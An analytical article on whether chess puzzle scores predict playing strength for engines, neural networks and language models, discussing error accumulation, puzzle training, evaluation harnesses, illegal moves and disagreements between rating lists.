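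The clearest mismatch between puzzle score and rating is between Leela's policy network and the smallest transformer. They solved 88.6% and 88.9% of the puzzles, a difference well within chance, but the Leela network is rated 267 points higher, which means it would be expected to score 82% in games between them. Three other programs solved between 95.4% and 95.9% of the puzzles, but their ratings span 171 points, and the one with the highest puzzle score doesn't have the highest rating.

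Ratings earned against bots on Lichess lead to much the same conclusion. Nine programs, including the language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, have both such a rating and a puzzle score, and 34 of their 36 pairs fall in the same order on both measures. Both exceptions involve Leela's policy network.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, found an even larger mismatch using the same puzzles. Their small policy network, with 6 million parameters, solved 65.3% of them and was rated 2105. In an earlier evaluation, Ruoss and colleagues' smallest transformer had solved 85.5% and was rated 2007. The new network was about 100 points stronger in games but missed more than twice as many puzzles.

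Its rating comes from 1,000 games against a single opponent, the 270-million-parameter transformer, so it could be somewhat too high or too low if the program does unusually well or badly against that opponent. A 20-point deficit on 10,000 puzzles is still far too large to ignore. As with Leela, the program that did better in games than its puzzle score suggested was a policy network, which picks a move in one pass instead of evaluating the position after each legal move.

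### The ceiling effect

Once a player solves nearly all the puzzles, further improvement barely changes its score, which is known as a ceiling effect. The two versions of Stockfish differ by about 20 puzzles out of 10,000, or 0.2 percentage points, yet the version with 50 milliseconds per legal move is rated 224 Elo points lower and would score 22% in games against the other.

Puzzle accuracy distinguishes players less well as their scores approach 100%. Under the Elo formula, on a test where all puzzles are equally hard, one extra percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points when the score is near 50%, about 37 near 95%, and about 176 near 99%. A mixed set reaches its ceiling more gradually, because the hardest puzzles still separate players after everyone has solved the easy ones.

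Using the odds of solving a puzzle instead of the percentage solved fixes part of the problem. A rise of only 2.5 points, from 95% to 97.5%, halves the number of mistakes and roughly doubles the odds. Stockfish has to be left out because its rounded score of 100.0% would give infinite odds. For the other ten programs, the ordinary correlation with Elo is 0.82 for puzzle accuracy and 0.94 for the logarithm of the odds. A straight line fitted to the converted scores still misses five of the ten ratings by more than 100 points, so the 100% ceiling explains only some of the mismatch. It can't explain the gap between Leela's policy network and the smallest transformer, since each missed over a thousand puzzles.

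Engine developers ran into the same ceiling decades ago. By 1993, Deep Thought had solved 297 of 299 positions from a popular book of tactics, and people were saying that the book was too easy for the best computers. Lang and Smith responded by collecting 5,551 positions, many of them harder, from about 25 sources. They guessed that 2–3% of their questions were faulty, but argued that this wouldn't matter much until programs could score 80%.

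A perfect player would score below 100% on such a test because it would lose points wherever the answer key is wrong. Among the highest scorers, the ranking increasingly depends on who agrees with the key's mistakes. Lichess puzzles have far fewer such errors, but their solutions come from Stockfish, so Stockfish's own score of 100.0% is less surprising.

### Does raising one score raise the other?

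A correlation between puzzle scores and playing strength across players doesn't show that training for puzzles would make any of them better at chess. Making a network larger seems to improve both. Between the smallest and the largest transformer, puzzle accuracy rose from 88.9% to 95.4% and tournament Elo from 2025 to 2299. But a larger network probably judges all kinds of positions better, including those in puzzles.

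In a narrower test, Lesort and colleagues used software to rewrite the instructions and examples given to language models, keeping the changes that raised their puzzle scores. Three models that had improved then each played short games against Stockfish, some with the original prompt and others with the model's best new one. The games began from the normal starting position or one of eight common openings, and stopped after the model had made ten moves.

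| Model | Puzzles solved | Median loss per move | Mean loss per move | Checkmated in 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% → 33.9% | 8 → 8 | 56 → 53 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% → 16.3% | 47 → 33 | 4,608 → 4,517 | 9 → 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% → 10.4% | 71 → 48 | 7,094 → 7,030 | 14 → 9 |

Losses are in centipawns, measured against Stockfish's best move. The puzzle scores are averages over three optimisation runs.

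None of the changes in mean loss was statistically significant. Flash Lite gained the most on puzzles but hardly changed in games, where it attempted more illegal moves (10 out of 267, up from 5 out of 278). The other two models had lower median losses and were checkmated less often (15 times instead of 23 in 60 games), but that drop in checkmates could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is weak evidence that puzzle gains fail to transfer, because it could only have detected a large improvement. Under the Elo formula, Flash Lite's puzzle gain corresponds to about 63 rating points. Detecting a difference that size from results alone would take roughly 230 full games with each prompt. Ten moves from a standard opening may also be too few for the model to reach many positions that resemble a puzzle.

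The four models rank in the same order by puzzle score and by quality of play when they use their original prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55% of the puzzles, had a median loss of only 3 centipawns per move and was never checkmated. Puzzle scores could therefore still be useful for choosing between models, even if a better prompt raises the score without improving play.

Lang and Smith report an encouraging anecdote from the engine era. The developers of Socrates II took positions their program could already solve and tuned its search to solve them faster, assuming that speed on these positions reflected strength. The program then won the main American computer championship. Nobody knows how much the tuning contributed, but it changed how the program searched in every position, which is more likely to carry over to games than better instructions for solving puzzles.

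### Judging the moves of ordinary games

A third approach takes positions from real games and ignores who won. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth's intrinsic ratings are the best-known example. An engine evaluates the moves available in each position, and a statistical model compares the player's choices with the alternatives. Regan and Haworth fitted the model to games by players of known rating, so they can estimate the rating that usually corresponds to a given quality of play.

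*Sliding Scale Problems* (2018) presents this method as a way to remove the opponent's influence, as a puzzle test does, while keeping the conditions of competitive play. Tournament players follow the same rules and give the game their full attention, whereas people take puzzle tests under varied conditions. The method also covers quiet positions and positions with several good moves, which puzzle collections leave out.

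Judging moves also gets more information from each game. Fifty games with 30 moves each after the opening provide 1,500 decisions to grade, while the fifty results alone would leave a margin of error of about ±96 rating points. The decisions within a game aren't fully independent, so grading them improves precision less than grading 1,500 independent decisions would, but the improvement can still be substantial.

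An older version of the idea counted how often a player chose the same move as a grandmaster. Lang and Smith objected that this method can't measure anyone stronger than the grandmasters, and that many positions have more than one correct move. Replacing the grandmaster with an engine resolves the first objection for human players, but the second still applies if the test only counts exact matches.

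Two programs can differ much more in puzzle accuracy than in how often they match Stockfish's top move. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks in several ways, including one to estimate the value of a position and another to copy Stockfish's chosen move. The first solved 77.5% of puzzles and the second 65.7%, but in ordinary positions they picked Stockfish's top move 58.5% and 56.7% of the time. Puzzles may reveal a real weakness that ordinary positions hide, or they may exaggerate one that rarely matters. Games between the two networks would show which is true.

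Intrinsic ratings still depend partly on the opponent, because a cautious opponent leads to simpler positions, where good moves are easier to find, and an aggressive one leads to harder decisions. The ratings are also based on the mistakes that people typically make. Few people of any rating play accurately for most of a game and then give away their queen, so the model has no good match for a program that does.

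The choice between median and mean matters here, as it does for puzzles. In Lesort and colleagues' games, the new prompt cut DeepSeek's median loss per move by 30% but its mean loss by only 2%, so whether DeepSeek's play appears clearly better depends on which figure is reported.

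## Why do puzzle scores and playing strength come apart?

Most Lichess puzzles ask the solver for one to three moves, while a game can easily ask for forty. Suppose one player makes a serious error on 1% of moves and another on 2%. On two-move puzzles they would score 98% and 96%, a difference that a test with a few hundred puzzles could easily miss. Over 40 moves, the first player avoids any serious error 67% of the time and the second only 45%:

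$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67 \qquad 0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

Puzzle scores can also be misleading when a model has trained on puzzles, and winning a game takes some skills that puzzles don't test.

### How errors add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how long a task a system can complete if any error ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of a clean run falls to *s* after

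$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For an even chance of a clean run, a player who errs on 1% of moves can go about 69 moves, one who errs on 2% about 34, and one who errs on 5% about 14. Halving a low error rate roughly doubles the length.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that nobody recovers from one. None of these assumptions is quite true in chess. Players win many games in which they make a bad move, because the opponent may fail to punish it. Some positions are also much more dangerous than others. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that even a weak player in extreme time trouble can have a fairly low blunder rate in a position with little danger.

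When a player's errors cluster in some games, more games have no errors than if the same number were spread evenly. A player who makes 40 moves per game and has a 2% chance of erring on each will play about 45% of games without an error. If the player instead errs on 4% of moves in half the games and never in the rest, the average is still 2%, but about 60% of games have no errors.

Language models may produce such clusters. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Among models that answered without written reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, although it almost never got the first step wrong. When the researchers put wrong answers into the earlier conversation, the models made more new errors. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. A language model might likewise play worse after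 seeing its own bad moves, but this experiment didn't involve chess.

Chinese chess, a related game that also ends in checkmate, provides more direct evidence. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, gave 12 language models 119 endgames in which the attacker can force mate, and had an engine defend. On average, the models won 11.1% of attempts when the mate took three attacking moves, 6.1% for four, 2.9% for five and 1.8% for six. Each extra move cut the success rate by about 45% on average. A constant error rate per move would produce this pattern, although the longer mates probably contain harder moves too.

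Two of these models would have scored almost equally on a test of the first move alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro began with the engine's preferred move in 45.1% of attempts and GPT-5.5 in 42.9%, but Gemini won 22.1% and GPT-5.5 only 9.0%. Some positions may have more than one winning first move, but this can't explain much of the difference, because the 12 models won only 0.8% of the attempts that began with any other move.

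### Queen and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Queen, the model that Bhaskar and colleagues built to explain its moves, gives a similar example in ordinary chess. It combines a small language model with a Leela Chess Zero network, which passes its internal representation of the position to the language model. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Queen, three general language models and C1-4B, an earlier language model trained on puzzles.

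Each model had to give the best move in 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. Every model except C1-4B also had to give the line that should follow. A move counted as a mistake if it lowered the win probability by at least 10 percentage points. Each model also played 32 games against engines.

| Model | Puzzles: whole line free of mistakes | Puzzles: first move not a mistake | Ordinary positions: first move not a mistake | Rating |
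|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 68.8% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | 82.5% | 89.0% | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.1% | 81.9% | 86.8% | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 53.5% | 73.6% | 1822 |
| C1-4B | Not tested | 43.2% | 38.8% | Lost every game |

Queen and Gemini differ by only 1.9 percentage points on whole puzzle lines, which is small enough to be due to chance. Under the Elo formula, that difference would correspond to about 15 rating points. Yet their ratings are 496 points apart, which gives Queen an expected score of 95% against Gemini.

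Much of that gap comes from mistakes in ordinary positions, where Queen's first move was a mistake 2.9% of the time and Gemini's 11%. At those rates, Queen would average 1.2 mistakes in 40 moves and Gemini 4.4. Queen would play 31% of 40-move games without a mistake, and Gemini fewer than 1%.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the puzzles were scored. To produce a whole line, a model must predict several moves without seeing the new positions, whereas in a game it sees the board before each move. Gemini was better at this, with 81% of the lines it started correctly staying free of mistakes, compared with 75% of Queen's. The instructions also set no length for the line, so a model that stopped early had fewer chances to make a mistake. Comparing first moves alone gives Queen a puzzle lead of 9 percentage points, or about 146 rating points under the Elo formula. That is closer to Queen's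 lead in the games, but still far smaller.

The ratings are rough. Queen and Gemini each played only 32 games, against opponents rated from 1978 to 2865, so the 95% margin for the gap between them is about ±240 points. Queen is clearly stronger, but its lead could be anywhere from 260 to 730 points. The calculation of clean games also treats mistakes as independent, and it uses positions from human games, which may be easier or harder than the ones these models reach.

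Queen gets its board input from the Leela network, so this is also not a comparison between two general language models. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced that network with a written description of the board in an early version of Queen, the share of puzzles with a good first move fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. Much of Queen's reliability in ordinary positions probably comes from the network, which plays at a near-superhuman level without search.

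### Training on puzzles

A model can also get a high puzzle score by training on very many puzzles. Ethan Tang showed this with KinGPT, a language model with only 25 million parameters that reads a position character by character and outputs a move. One version trained on 13.3 million positions from Lichess puzzles, another on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish, and a third on both.

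Tang gave them 300 puzzles that end in mate within one, two or three moves, and required every move to be right:

| Model | Parameters | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles and engine games | 25 million | 74.5% |
| KinGPT, puzzles only | 25 million | 71.9% |
| Stockfish 18 at its lowest skill level | — | 63.7% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 3 billion | 16.1% |
| KinGPT, engine games only | 25 million | 2.1% |

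ChessGPT is a general language model that other researchers trained further on chess games, puzzles and websites. KinGPT solved more than four times as many of these puzzles as ChessGPT, with less than a hundredth of the parameters. KinGPT can't simply have memorised the answers, because Tang removed the test positions from its training data.

The version trained only on engine games is weak evidence about whether game experience helps with puzzles. It trained on about 1/240 as many positions as the puzzle version, and it produced a legal move only 28% of the time, so it had barely learned the rules.

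KinGPT also did better than C1-4B, finding the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles from 20 themes, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B. This comparison is less exact, because Tang couldn't get the puzzles that C1-4B's developers used and drew a new sample with the same themes.

Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high puzzle scores of chess-trained language models, and describes KinGPT as unable to generalise beyond puzzles. The first claim is plausible, but the second is untested, since KinGPT played no full games. Its small size doesn't settle the question, because the smallest transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached a tournament Elo of 2025 with 9 million parameters. That model, however, learned from positions in ordinary games. Tang's results do show that a very small model can get a high puzzle score without training on games. A match against Stockfish's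 lowest level would show how much of that skill carries over to full games, because KinGPT solves at least as many mate puzzles as that opponent.

Tuning a prompt on puzzles might have a similar effect. In some of their prompt tuning, Lesort and colleagues gave the model feedback after a wrong answer, telling it to reassess "forcing checks, captures, threats, and replies". This is good advice when a tactic exists, but it may not help the model find a quiet move. That could be one reason the prompts that did better on puzzles brought no clear gain in games.

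### C1-4B

C1-4B, the model trained in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), did play games. It started as a general model with 4 billion parameters that solved almost no puzzles. Tang, Wen and colleagues gave Stockfish's solutions to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote explanations that read as if the moves had been worked out without Stockfish's help. They trained C1-4B on about 40,000 of these explanations, and then on further puzzles where it was rewarded only for finding the right first move.

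A model taught with lessons written by another model solved 48.1% of 900 puzzles, compared with 40.8% for the model that wrote the lessons. The developers chose puzzles because each has a single best answer, and they acknowledge that positions with several reasonable moves would need a different kind of reward.

In Bhaskar and colleagues' tests, C1-4B was the only model that did worse in ordinary positions than in puzzles. It avoided a mistake on the first move in 43.2% of puzzles and 38.8% of ordinary positions. On its own, that drop is barely larger than chance would produce, but the other four models did 5 to 20 points better in ordinary positions. Ordinary positions should be easier by this measure because they usually allow more than one acceptable move. C1-4B may have been looking for combinations that weren't there, though nobody checked its wrong answers for this.

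C1-4B's 32 losses show only that it is probably below 1800 on the rating scale used for its opponents. Even the weakest opponent was rated 1978, and a player rated 1800 would have about a 5% chance of losing all 32 games, assuming no draws. Bhaskar and colleagues list C1-4B's rating as 514, but that number is evidently a floor for models that score no points, since they give it to two cut-down versions of Queen that found good first moves in only 9.7% and 1.3% of puzzles. The results from ordinary positions are more informative, because a model that makes a mistake on 61% of its moves would make about 24 mistakes in a 40-move game.

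Queen's training drew on a wider range of positions. In each round, Bhaskar and colleagues collected about 210,000 positions from human games, 115,000 from puzzles, and 50,000 to 100,000 from Queen's own games against Stockfish, including every position where it made a mistake. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds. They didn't train a version on puzzles alone, so the contribution of the game positions is unknown.

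### Finishing a won game

A puzzle about winning a queen ends once the queen is won, but in a game the player still has to checkmate the opponent. The transformers that Ruoss and colleagues trained sometimes failed to deliver checkmate because of how they learned to judge positions.

The networks' training data gave every position with a forced mate a win probability of 100%, however long the mate would take. The networks also sorted win probabilities into 128 equal classes. Under the Lichess formula, every advantage of more than about 13 pawns falls into the top class. Training of this kind doesn't reward a network for choosing a mate in three over a mate in five, or even over a merely overwhelming position.

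In one game against a person, the smallest network played for a mate in five when it had a mate in three. The longer mate would still have won if the network had completed it. However, the network doesn't store a plan between moves, so it may start a different one on the next move, and a longer game gives it more chances to make a serious mistake.

Mate puzzles rarely reveal whether a network keeps switching between winning plans, because Lichess selects positions where only one move leads to mate (except for mates in one).

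The ratings also don't show the full effect of the networks' trouble finishing won games, because an engine helped in the positions where that trouble was greatest. When a network's top five moves all had predicted win probabilities above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues confirmed this with Stockfish and then played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest.

*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) reports the same weakness in SOLIS, another network that plays without search. SOLIS also treats a mate in one and a mate in twenty as equally good, and it drew one game after having many winning moves available for several turns.

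Language models can also fail to finish because they mispredict the defender's replies. In the Chinese chess experiment, models could try out a line on a copy of the board, but they had to supply the defender's replies themselves. In 49% of the cases that Chai and colleagues could compare, the engine played a different reply from the one the model had supplied. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 46 of the 119 positions at least once in three attempts, but won only seven of them all three times. A single success on a puzzle may therefore overstate how reliably a model can win from that position.

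### Repetition and the clock

Repetition can also turn a won game into a draw. Ruoss and colleagues' networks receive only a FEN line, so they can't detect whether a position has occurred before. As a partial fix, the researchers checked whether the chosen move would repeat a position for the third time and, if so, set its win probability to 50%. A network will then avoid the move when it is winning but may choose it when it is losing.

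The software looks only one move ahead for draws by repetition, so an opponent can still force the network to repeat with a series of checks. By the time the software detects the threat, every legal move may lead to the draw. SOLIS drew a winning position against Stockfish this way. Puzzles can't test for this weakness because they begin without any earlier positions to repeat.

The clock matters most for people. According to *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), players' average loss per move rises from 60 centipawns when they have plenty of time to 136 when they have almost none. Some of this increase could reflect harder positions late in the game. But when the researchers changed only the clock, the blunder rate of a network trained to imitate people rose from 5.2% with full time to 8.8% with 2% of the time left.

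A time limit could also change the order of language models. Lesort and colleagues measured how long each model took per puzzle position:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Time per position | Time for 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 86 seconds | 57 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 21 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 0.7 seconds | 27 seconds |

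At these speeds, Muse Spark would run out of time after two moves of a three-minute blitz game and Luna after eight, while Flash Lite would have most of its time left. In an untimed puzzle test, being slow doesn't lower a model's score.

### When several moves are good

Puzzles have one right answer, but ordinary positions often have several, and a player needs to know how much worse the alternatives are. This helps explain a result from Ruoss and colleagues, who trained one small network to estimate the value of a position and another to copy Stockfish's move. The two networks matched Stockfish's top move almost equally often, but their scores on puzzles differed by about 12 percentage points.

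Ruoss and colleagues also had networks trained in these two ways play each other. The value network was 257 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of 81%. The other network's lower puzzle score therefore reflected a real weakness, one that barely showed in the count of exact matches.

Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the copying network is weaker because its training data contains only the best move in each position. If so, it probably chooses much worse moves when it misses the best one. A count of exact matches can't show this, because playing the second-best move and blundering a queen each count as one error.

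Two strong players can also choose different moves without either being wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues collected 1,000 positions with at least five moves within 3 percentage points of the best move. Queen and the Leela network inside it chose different moves in 54% of these positions.

### Stronger in games than in puzzles

Leela's policy network and the small network from Monroe and Chalmers both play better than their puzzle scores suggest. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a 40-move game contains two moments that resemble a puzzle and 38 ordinary moves, and consider three imaginary players:

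| Player | Fails in puzzle-like moments | Makes a mistake on other moves | Games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 3% | 23% |
| B | 15% | 1% | 49% |
| C | 35% | 0.5% | 35% |

Players A and B would get the same puzzle score, but B plays twice as many clean games. Player C is much worse at puzzles than A but still plays more clean games, because ordinary moves are much more common than puzzle-like ones.

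The two real networks may resemble player C, but this is conjecture. Leela's networks learned from complete games that the program played against itself, using search to improve on the network's first choice of move. This training may have taught the policy network to play soundly in quiet positions. One way to test this explanation would be to grade its moves in such positions against those of Ruoss and colleagues' smallest transformer, which solves about as many puzzles but is rated 267 points lower.

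Another possibility is that policy networks are particularly bad at puzzles. Because they don't evaluate the position a move leads to, they may overlook a sacrifice that looks wrong at first. The evidence for this is mixed. Leela's value network leads its policy network by 191 rating points on puzzles, when solve rates are converted with the Elo formula, but by only 126 in games. For AlphaZero, the two leads are almost equal, at 221 and 215 points. The gap between the small value and copying networks is instead larger in games, at 257 points, than on puzzles, at about 102.

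Leela's policy network also receives the earlier moves of the game, while the transformer sees only the current position. Knowing the earlier moves helps Leela avoid repetitions in games but probably makes little difference in puzzles. This is unlikely to explain most of the 267 points, because drawing a tenth of all games instead of winning them would lower a rating by only about 44 points.

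## What changes when the player is a language model?

An engine can only play legal moves, because its code generates the list it chooses from. A language model writes its move as text, which may name an illegal move or no move at all. Evaluators therefore need a harness, the software that shows the model the board, reads its move and handles illegal ones. The harness's design can change a model's rating by hundreds of points.

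### What a harness decides

Kolasani and colleagues changed several of these choices one at a time in LLM Chess, their 2025 evaluation. In the standard version, the model plays Black and can ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It doesn't see earlier moves. It loses if it gives three invalid answers in one exchange or goes through ten exchanges without moving. A game that reaches 100 moves is a draw.

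Two models, both at low reasoning effort, played 30 games with each version against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. These are their scores:

| Change to the harness | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 73% |
| Position given as FEN | 63% | 95% |
| Legal moves always shown | 68% | 93% |
| Board and legal moves always shown, so the model only has to move | 72% | 97% |
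| Earlier moves added | 75% | 77% |
| No list of legal moves | 37% | 87% |

With 30 games per version, differences of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Most of the differences in the table are that small, including o4-mini's apparent improvement without the list of legal moves. But o4-mini's rise from 22 points out of 30 to 29, when it no longer had to ask for information, is probably real. Under the Elo formula, that rise corresponds to about 410 rating points, although changing the score of 29 by half a point would change that figure by 75 to 120.

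*A Harness for LLM Chess*, by the developer of one such program, argues that language models are terrible at chess mostly because people prompt them badly. The o4-mini results partly support this, but they only show that a better harness helps a model beat an opponent that moves at random, which is far from playing well.

The number of attempts allowed per move matters because a game has so many moves. If each attempt is legal with probability *q* and the harness allows *k* attempts, the chance of forfeiting a 40-move game is

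$$F = 1 - \left(1 - (1-q)^k\right)^{40}$$

| Legal moves per attempt | One attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 18% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 98% | 55% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 90% | 99% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 6% |

A model that makes legal moves 98% of the time would forfeit more than half its games if the first illegal move lost the game, but almost none if it were allowed a single retry. These estimates treat attempts as independent, which is optimistic because a model that has tracked a bishop's position incorrectly may well try to move it from the wrong square again.

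A FEN line gives the position of every piece, whereas a model given a list of moves has to work out the positions itself. In ChessArena, Liu and colleagues gave models the same 1,000 positions in both formats, without listing the legal moves. OpenAI's o3 chose a legal move 98% of the time with FEN and 87% with only the game's moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 86% to 69%, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking from 91% to 44%. Doubao's responses showed it trying to rebuild the board from the moves, which is harder late in a game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 68% to 77%, so FEN isn't always the easier format.

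Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model writes before it answers, can matter more than any of this. In LLM Chess, o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium, or about 4.5 and 1.7 blunders in a 40-move game. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating, estimated from real results using Glicko-2*, a public list that ties its ratings to engines with fixed Lichess ratings, shows a much larger effect. In mid-November 2026, it gave Gemini 3 Pro a rating of 1963 at high effort, after 51 games, and 623 at medium, after 34. But more effort didn't help every model. GPT-5.5's ratings at four effort settings ranged from 378 to 523, and the highest was at the lowest setting.

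Models that reason longer are also more likely to reach a token or time limit. Liu and colleagues allowed reasoning models 16,384 tokens per move, while Epoch AI allows a million per puzzle. Kolasani and colleagues found that OpenAI's models timed out more often at higher reasoning effort. They excluded games with timeouts from the results against the random player but included them in those against a chess engine, so a timeout could affect a model's Elo rating but not its score against the random player.

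### The main evaluations

In the first of LLM Chess's two stages, 44 models played against an opponent that moved at random. The reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, and the other models won 0.7%. Only o3 at medium reasoning effort won all 30 of its games.

The strongest models then played Komodo Dragon, an engine with adjustable levels. Its developers estimate that the lowest level is worth about 250 points on Chess.com and that each further level adds 125. Against levels rated from 250 to 1375, o3 at low effort earned a rating of 758. According to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the project now combines games from both stages by first rating the random player against Dragon. It leaves the rating blank for a model that wins or loses every game.

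In ChessArena, 13 language models played over 800 games, mostly against one another. The evaluators started every player at 1500 and updated the ratings with Glicko, the predecessor of Glicko-2. Models could play in four modes. Bullet forbids written reasoning, Blitz allows it, Standard requires it, and Blindfold gives the model the moves played so far instead of the current position. The pool also included a player that chose moves at random and Maia-1100, a network trained to imitate weaker human players.

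No language model beat Maia-1100, which finished with a rating of 2220. The best, o3, reached 1948, which gives it an expected score of 17% against Maia. Several language models finished below the random player's rating of 1524, mainly because they forfeited so many games.

Google and the data-science site Kaggle run Game Arena, where every model plays every other. Google planned more than a hundred matches per pair, but the organisers later said 40 or more, in a statement quoted by Chessdom. The models get only text and can't use tools such as a chess engine.

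Game Arena is best known for an exhibition in August 2025, which didn't count towards its leaderboard. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes it as a knockout between eight models, with up to four games per match. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. That score doesn't settle which model is stronger, because if two models were equally strong and never drew, a given one of them would win all four games one time in sixteen.

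Illegal moves decided some of these matches. According to *Deep Research Report*, a machine-written summary, a model had four attempts to find a legal move, and Kimi K2 lost all four of its games to o3 within eight moves because it failed to find one. The Spectator noted, though, that most games in the event ended in checkmate.

A fourth benchmark, ChessBench, reports legality, move quality and Elo separately. Its legality measure, coherence, is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. In July 2026, GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence (0.915), while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy (0.740) and Elo (1149). These figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's Claude about the benchmark's results.

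### Why the ratings differ by a thousand points

Gemini 3.1 Pro received several ratings in 2026, including 1149 on ChessBench. In April it led the "Reasoning" half of the AI Chess Leaderboard with 1869 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). By mid-November the Lichess-anchored list rated it 2037 at medium effort and 2178 at high effort, and it had a rating of 2201 in the test that compared it with Queen.

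Older models show how much of such a gap can come from the scale alone. ChessArena and the Lichess-anchored list both include Maia-1100 and a random player. These two are 696 points apart in ChessArena and 1,228 points apart on the list, so the list's scale is both lower and more stretched out. A straight line through the two shared players converts one scale to the other:

$$R_{\text{list}} \approx 400 + 1.76 \times (R_{\text{ChessArena}} - 1524)$$

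| Player | ChessArena | Converted | Lichess-anchored list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | 2220 | 1628 | 1628 |
| o3 | 1948 | 1148 | 1334 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1623 | 575 | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1616 | 562 | 345 |
| Random player | 1524 | 400 | 400 |

The ChessArena ratings here are from games in which the models did not receive a list of legal moves. Before conversion, the three language models' ratings differ by an average of 1,129 points between the two evaluations. After conversion, they differ by 285, so about three-quarters of the disagreement comes from the difference in scales. This calculation is rough, partly because the rating list sets a random player at 400 by convention, that being the lowest rating on Lichess. For o3, the remaining difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval on the rating list runs from 1079 to 1589.

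o3's LLM Chess rating of 758 is still about 400 points below its converted ChessArena rating. Low reasoning effort probably explains some of the gap. LLM Chess also uses Chess.com ratings instead of Lichess ones, and requires the model to ask for the board. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time for o3, so we don't know how much each contributes.

Differences in scale can't explain other disagreements. ChessBench rates GPT-5.5 at 1119, only 30 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Lichess-anchored list, GPT-5.5's best rating is more than 1,500 points below Gemini's. A different anchor would move both models by the same amount, and stretching the scale couldn't plausibly turn a 30-point gap into a 1,500-point one. The two evaluations must have tested at least one of the models under very different conditions. Effort is an obvious possible cause, given Gemini 3 Pro's 1,340-point drop,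 but the ChessBench essay doesn't give the settings.

Some published "Elo" figures aren't based on games. In May 2024, *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* gave GPT-4o an "adjusted Elo" of 1790 for solving half of 1,000 puzzles. A later version of GPT-4o has a rating of −53 on the Lichess-anchored list, after 211 games. Negative ratings are valid, but this one is 453 points below that of an opponent that moves at random.

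### Are illegal moves the main limit?

The ChessBench essay argues that language models play weakly because of a deeper failure, in which they lose track of the board and forfeit games by making illegal moves. Its main evidence is that an unspecified Claude Opus model went from 8% legal moves to 73% when it was given a list of legal moves.

The benchmark's numbers don't fit this argument well. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a coherence of 0.810, so at most 19% of its games contain an illegal move. If it loses all of those and scores 50% overall, it scores 0.50/0.81, or 62%, in the other games, which is worth about 83 more rating points. That would raise its rating from 1149 to roughly 1230, still far below the 2500-rated grandmaster the essay uses for comparison. Forfeits would lower the rating more against opponents that the model otherwise beats easily, but GPT-5.4 is also evidence against the argument,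 because it had the highest coherence and was still rated 120 points below Gemini.

Even when the model only had to copy a move from a list of legal ones, just 73% of its moves were legal, so at least some of the illegal moves happened because it didn't follow instructions.

Liu and colleagues ran a better test, because they recorded how good the moves were as well as whether they were legal. Each model chose a move in 1,000 positions, once with the legal moves listed and once without:

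| Player | Legal moves listed | One of Stockfish's top three | Legal but weaker | Illegal or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | 62.0% | 36.0% | 2.0% |
| o3 | Yes | 58.7% | 40.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 40.5% | 45.0% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 37.6% | 61.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 29.3% | 42.3% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 25.9% | 71.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 2.1% | 7.7% | 90.2% |
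| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 13.4% | 82.8% | 3.8% |
| Maia-1100 | No | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Random player | Yes | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% |

With the list, the three stronger language models stopped making nearly all of their illegal moves, but they played weak legal moves instead and found a top-three move no more often. Qwen3-8B improved, but only to about the level of random choice, so it may have been picking from the list with little understanding of the position.

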